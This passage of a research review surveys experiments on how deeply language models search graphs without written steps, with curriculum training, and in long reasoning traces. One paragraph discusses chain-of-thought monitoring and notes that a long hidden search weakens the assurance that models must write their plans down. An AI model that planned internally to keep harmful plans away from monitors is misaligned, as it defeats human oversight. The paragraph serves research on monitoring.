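| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
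| GPT-5.4 | Prompt without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt with three solved examples | 7 |

Arm length matters more than the number of nodes in these graphs. Fine-tuned GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two arms of six edges each, but solved a 31-node graph with ten arms of three edges each.

The entries in the last column reflect different levels of accuracy. The fine-tuned models were nearly perfect on the shapes they solved, whereas a prompted model only had to beat chance by a clear margin on one shape. With ten arms and 100 test graphs, 26% correct was enough. The margin was still strict enough to exclude GPT-5.4 without examples at depth 6. It scored above chance on all five shapes, and the five results together would be very unlikely from guessing, but no single result was large enough to count.

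The fine-tuning results also have gaps that a fixed limit on depth would not produce. At depth 5, GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten arms but was at chance with four. Qwen 3-32B solved only graphs with four and five arms. Some of these failures probably come from luck in training, as in Saparov and colleagues' experiments with models that differed only in their random seed.

### Beyond the training depth

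Once a model had learned the task, it could often search deeper than it had in training. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the version trained on the hardest shape it could solve and tested it at depths up to 10. Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8, and GPT-4o did at least as well. Qwen 2.5-7B did not get past its training depth of 3.

In 95% of its mistakes, the model chose the correct arm but named a node too far along it, which in the ten-node example would mean writing 2 instead of 8. A model would make this mistake if it traced the arm back from the goal and stopped too early, but not if it guessed among the children of the start node. The score for the first step therefore understates how much of the search the model completed.

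The small transformer's attention suggests the same conclusion. On graphs with four or five arms, attention was stronger on the arm with the goal and moved along it in order, from the goal in the earlier layers to edges closer and closer to the start in later ones. Xu and colleagues did not run the same probe on the large models.

Written steps made the task much easier. When Xu and colleagues trained the large models to write the arm backwards from the goal, training took about 20 updates, and the models were nearly perfect even at depth 20. They then trained the small transformer on the same written answers and removed the nodes one at a time until only the first step was left. With two arms, this raised its hidden search from depth 3 to depth 6. The network was therefore capable of a longer search than it had learned through ordinary training. With three or more arms, it still failed at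 depth 4.

### A longer hidden search with easier examples

Different training can extend the hidden search much further. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to name the next step of a proof without writing anything first. Each proof is a graph turned into sentences, and the deepest ones have two branches. Training began with lookaheads of 1 to 8, and the maximum rose by 8 whenever accuracy on recent examples reached 98%. The model eventually reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads of up to 256.

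A model trained on the full range from the start levelled off at about 45%, roughly what it would get by guessing between two branches. For maximum lookaheads up to 128, training on the full range also worked, though it took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. Raising the difficulty in stages therefore can't explain most of the gap between these results and a ceiling of five. Both of Huang and colleagues' versions mixed easy and hard problems, while Xu and colleagues deliberately trained each model at a single depth to see whether it would discover the search without easier cases to learn from.

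The amount of training also differs. Judging by the reported computation, the run up to lookahead 256 processed roughly 70 billion tokens, whereas Qwen 3-32B was trained on 2,000 graphs. No experiment has separated the two factors, but Frydenlund's success with mixed arm lengths suggests that the easy cases matter.

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it can't cover 256 edges by tracing one edge per layer. Doubling the path length eight times would be enough, so something like path merging is plausible. The model might instead use a regularity in the generated problems, and the accuracy scores are consistent with either explanation.

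Progress slowed as training continued. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off to estimate the greatest lookahead each model could learn. For three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the estimates were 51, 82 and 235. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that size helps, which Saparov and colleagues did not find in their much smaller models. More branches slowed learning. With the same computation, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 128 with two branches and 64 with four.

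The length of the hidden search also matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. Xu and colleagues regard the low limit they found on hidden search as reassuring, because a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down. This argument is weakened by the later result, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned a long hidden search, although only through extensive training on that one skill.

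### Reasoning models on long paths

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) set no limit on how much models could write. They tested two language models, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two reasoning models trained to work through problems in writing, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also ran the larger o3 on a few of the hardest problems. Newer models have long since overtaken all five, so the scores show how models performed in 2025.

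The prompt lists a graph's edges and asks for a path between two nodes. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 children, the lookahead ranges from 2 to 800, and there are ten graphs for each combination. Unlike path-star graphs, these graphs contain extra nodes and edges that the generator attaches at random. An answer counts as correct only if the whole path is valid.

On an older benchmark with a typical lookahead below 2, o3-mini had scored 99% and R1 96%. On the new graphs, accuracy fell abruptly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when the start node had more children. The two language models without reasoning training failed at smaller lookaheads still. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more.

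The team also tested the models on plain chains with depths of 2 to 1,536. A chain requires no search, only repeated edge lookup. The models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but still failed on long ones. When the edges appeared in the order of the path, every model was nearly perfect.

Rare lookup errors could explain much of this drop. A model that gets one lookup in 285 wrong would complete about half of chains with 200 edges, but only 6% of those with 800. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this accumulation of errors from failure at the first step. The error rate may also rise with the length of the list, which would make the drop steeper.

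### Why running out of tokens is an unlikely cause

A model might fail on a long path because its answer reaches the maximum length. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each answer ended and found that R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the limit, although V3 and GPT-4o did so more often. The number of tokens rose with lookahead, peaked at medium values and then fell, so the models wrote less than they could on the hardest graphs. The results on ordered chains are also evidence against the length limit as an explanation, since the correct path there is just as long. A few requests for the largest graphs failed because they were too big for the service, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures.

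This is good evidence against a hard limit on tokens. It is weaker evidence that the models were unable to finish, because the token count would also fall if they had learned to stop long searches early.

R1's reasoning is visible, so the researchers could look for its mistakes in 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed, all with lookaheads of at least 300. It overlooked an edge partway along the route in 15 of them, missed a whole branch by overlooking one of the start node's edges in five, and invented an edge in two. Among 20 cases in which it gave a wrong path, invented edges were the most common error, with 16. After the first mistake, the later steps were often consistent with the edge list, so the model continued along the wrong branch.

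Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned the same graphs into sentences about fictional attributes and asked only for the next step of the proof. Accuracy now fell at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32. It settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored best on the hardest problems but wrote fewer than ten tokens on average, so it probably led by guessing more often. Scoring only the next step can therefore hide a complete failure to search that scoring the full path would reveal.

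### Newer models

No published test appears to repeat these graphs with 2026 models, but three comparable ones give a mixed picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes GraphWalks, a test in which a directed graph fills up to a million tokens of the prompt. The model must either name the parents of a node or find the nodes at a given distance. The scores are F1 percentages, which penalise both missing and extra nodes:

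| Task and prompt length | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Nodes at a distance, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Nodes at a distance, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Naming a node's parents means looking up edges in reverse, and Mythos 5 does this almost without error in very long lists. R1's searches went wrong because of errors in edge lookup. Searching over several edges is still harder. Anthropic corrected the scoring rule for its own models and took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI, so the comparison between companies is only approximate.

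Tran and Saparov (October 2026) tested eight models in *GraphNIAH* on graphs of scientific papers, with citations treated as two-way links. The prompt contains the papers' descriptions and references, and the model must say whether one paper is connected to another. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered no. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching too early, which resembles the shorter answers on the hardest graphs of 2025. The paths in *GraphNIAH* are much shorter than the ones R1 could follow, but each link must be found in a long bibliography, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show that models got worse.

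*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports more favourable results for Gemini 3.0 Pro on a planning task. When the model could write out its reasoning, it found highly efficient plans for rearranging stacks of blocks. It also did well, though less so, when the same problems appeared as abstract graphs, so ordinary knowledge about blocks can't explain all of its success.

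### What written steps add

Setting the main results side by side shows how much depends on the output and the training:

| Output | Model | Training on the task | Lookahead reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | Qwen 3-32B | One depth at a time | 5 |
| Next step only | Qwen3-0.6B | Lookaheads raised in stages | 256 |
| Arm written back from the goal | Qwen 3-32B | Complete written answers | 20, the greatest tested |
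| Free reasoning, then the path | R1 and o3-mini | None by the researchers | About 100 to 200 |

The two rows for Qwen 3-32B give the cleanest comparison because they use the same model and type of graph. With written steps, a longer arm requires more output but not a deeper network. The results for R1 and o3-mini suggest a larger benefit of the same kind, but the graphs, models and training all differ, so the ratio of 200 to 5 does not measure that benefit.

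Written steps also change how models fail. Models that answer at once mostly fail to find the right arm. A reasoning model can try several arms, so it doesn't need to look far ahead. Its search fails when it misreads one edge out of hundreds and never goes back to check.

### What the scores leave open

In the small-model experiments, researchers control everything the network has seen, but a large model's pretraining may already include graph puzzles, search algorithms and worked solutions. Three examples in a prompt are hardly enough to teach GPT-5.4 to search, so its improvement with them more likely came from an ability it already had. Huang and colleagues found that, with equal computation, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 when it started from its pretrained weights and 23 when it started from random ones. That comparison doesn't show whether pretraining supplied a search method,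 better edge lookup or just weights that are easier to train.

Another difference is that most of the small models use a single token for each node. A large model's tokenizer may encode the label 860 as one token or three, and it usually splits an invented word such as "zdedoa" into several. When a label has several tokens, the model must match all of them to find an edge, and it can confuse labels that share a part. An apparent search error may therefore come from misreading a label. Testing the same graphs with single-token labels would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

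None of these tests shows which algorithm the network uses. A model that reaches depth 5 could be tracing the arm from the goal, merging stretches of route or comparing rough distances. R1's written reasoning records which edges it considered, but not how its layers found or missed them. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of GPT-5.4 or o3. The Qwen and Pythia weights are public, so researchers could apply activation patching to the fine-tuned versions, starting with the one that searches 256 edges ahead in 28 layers.
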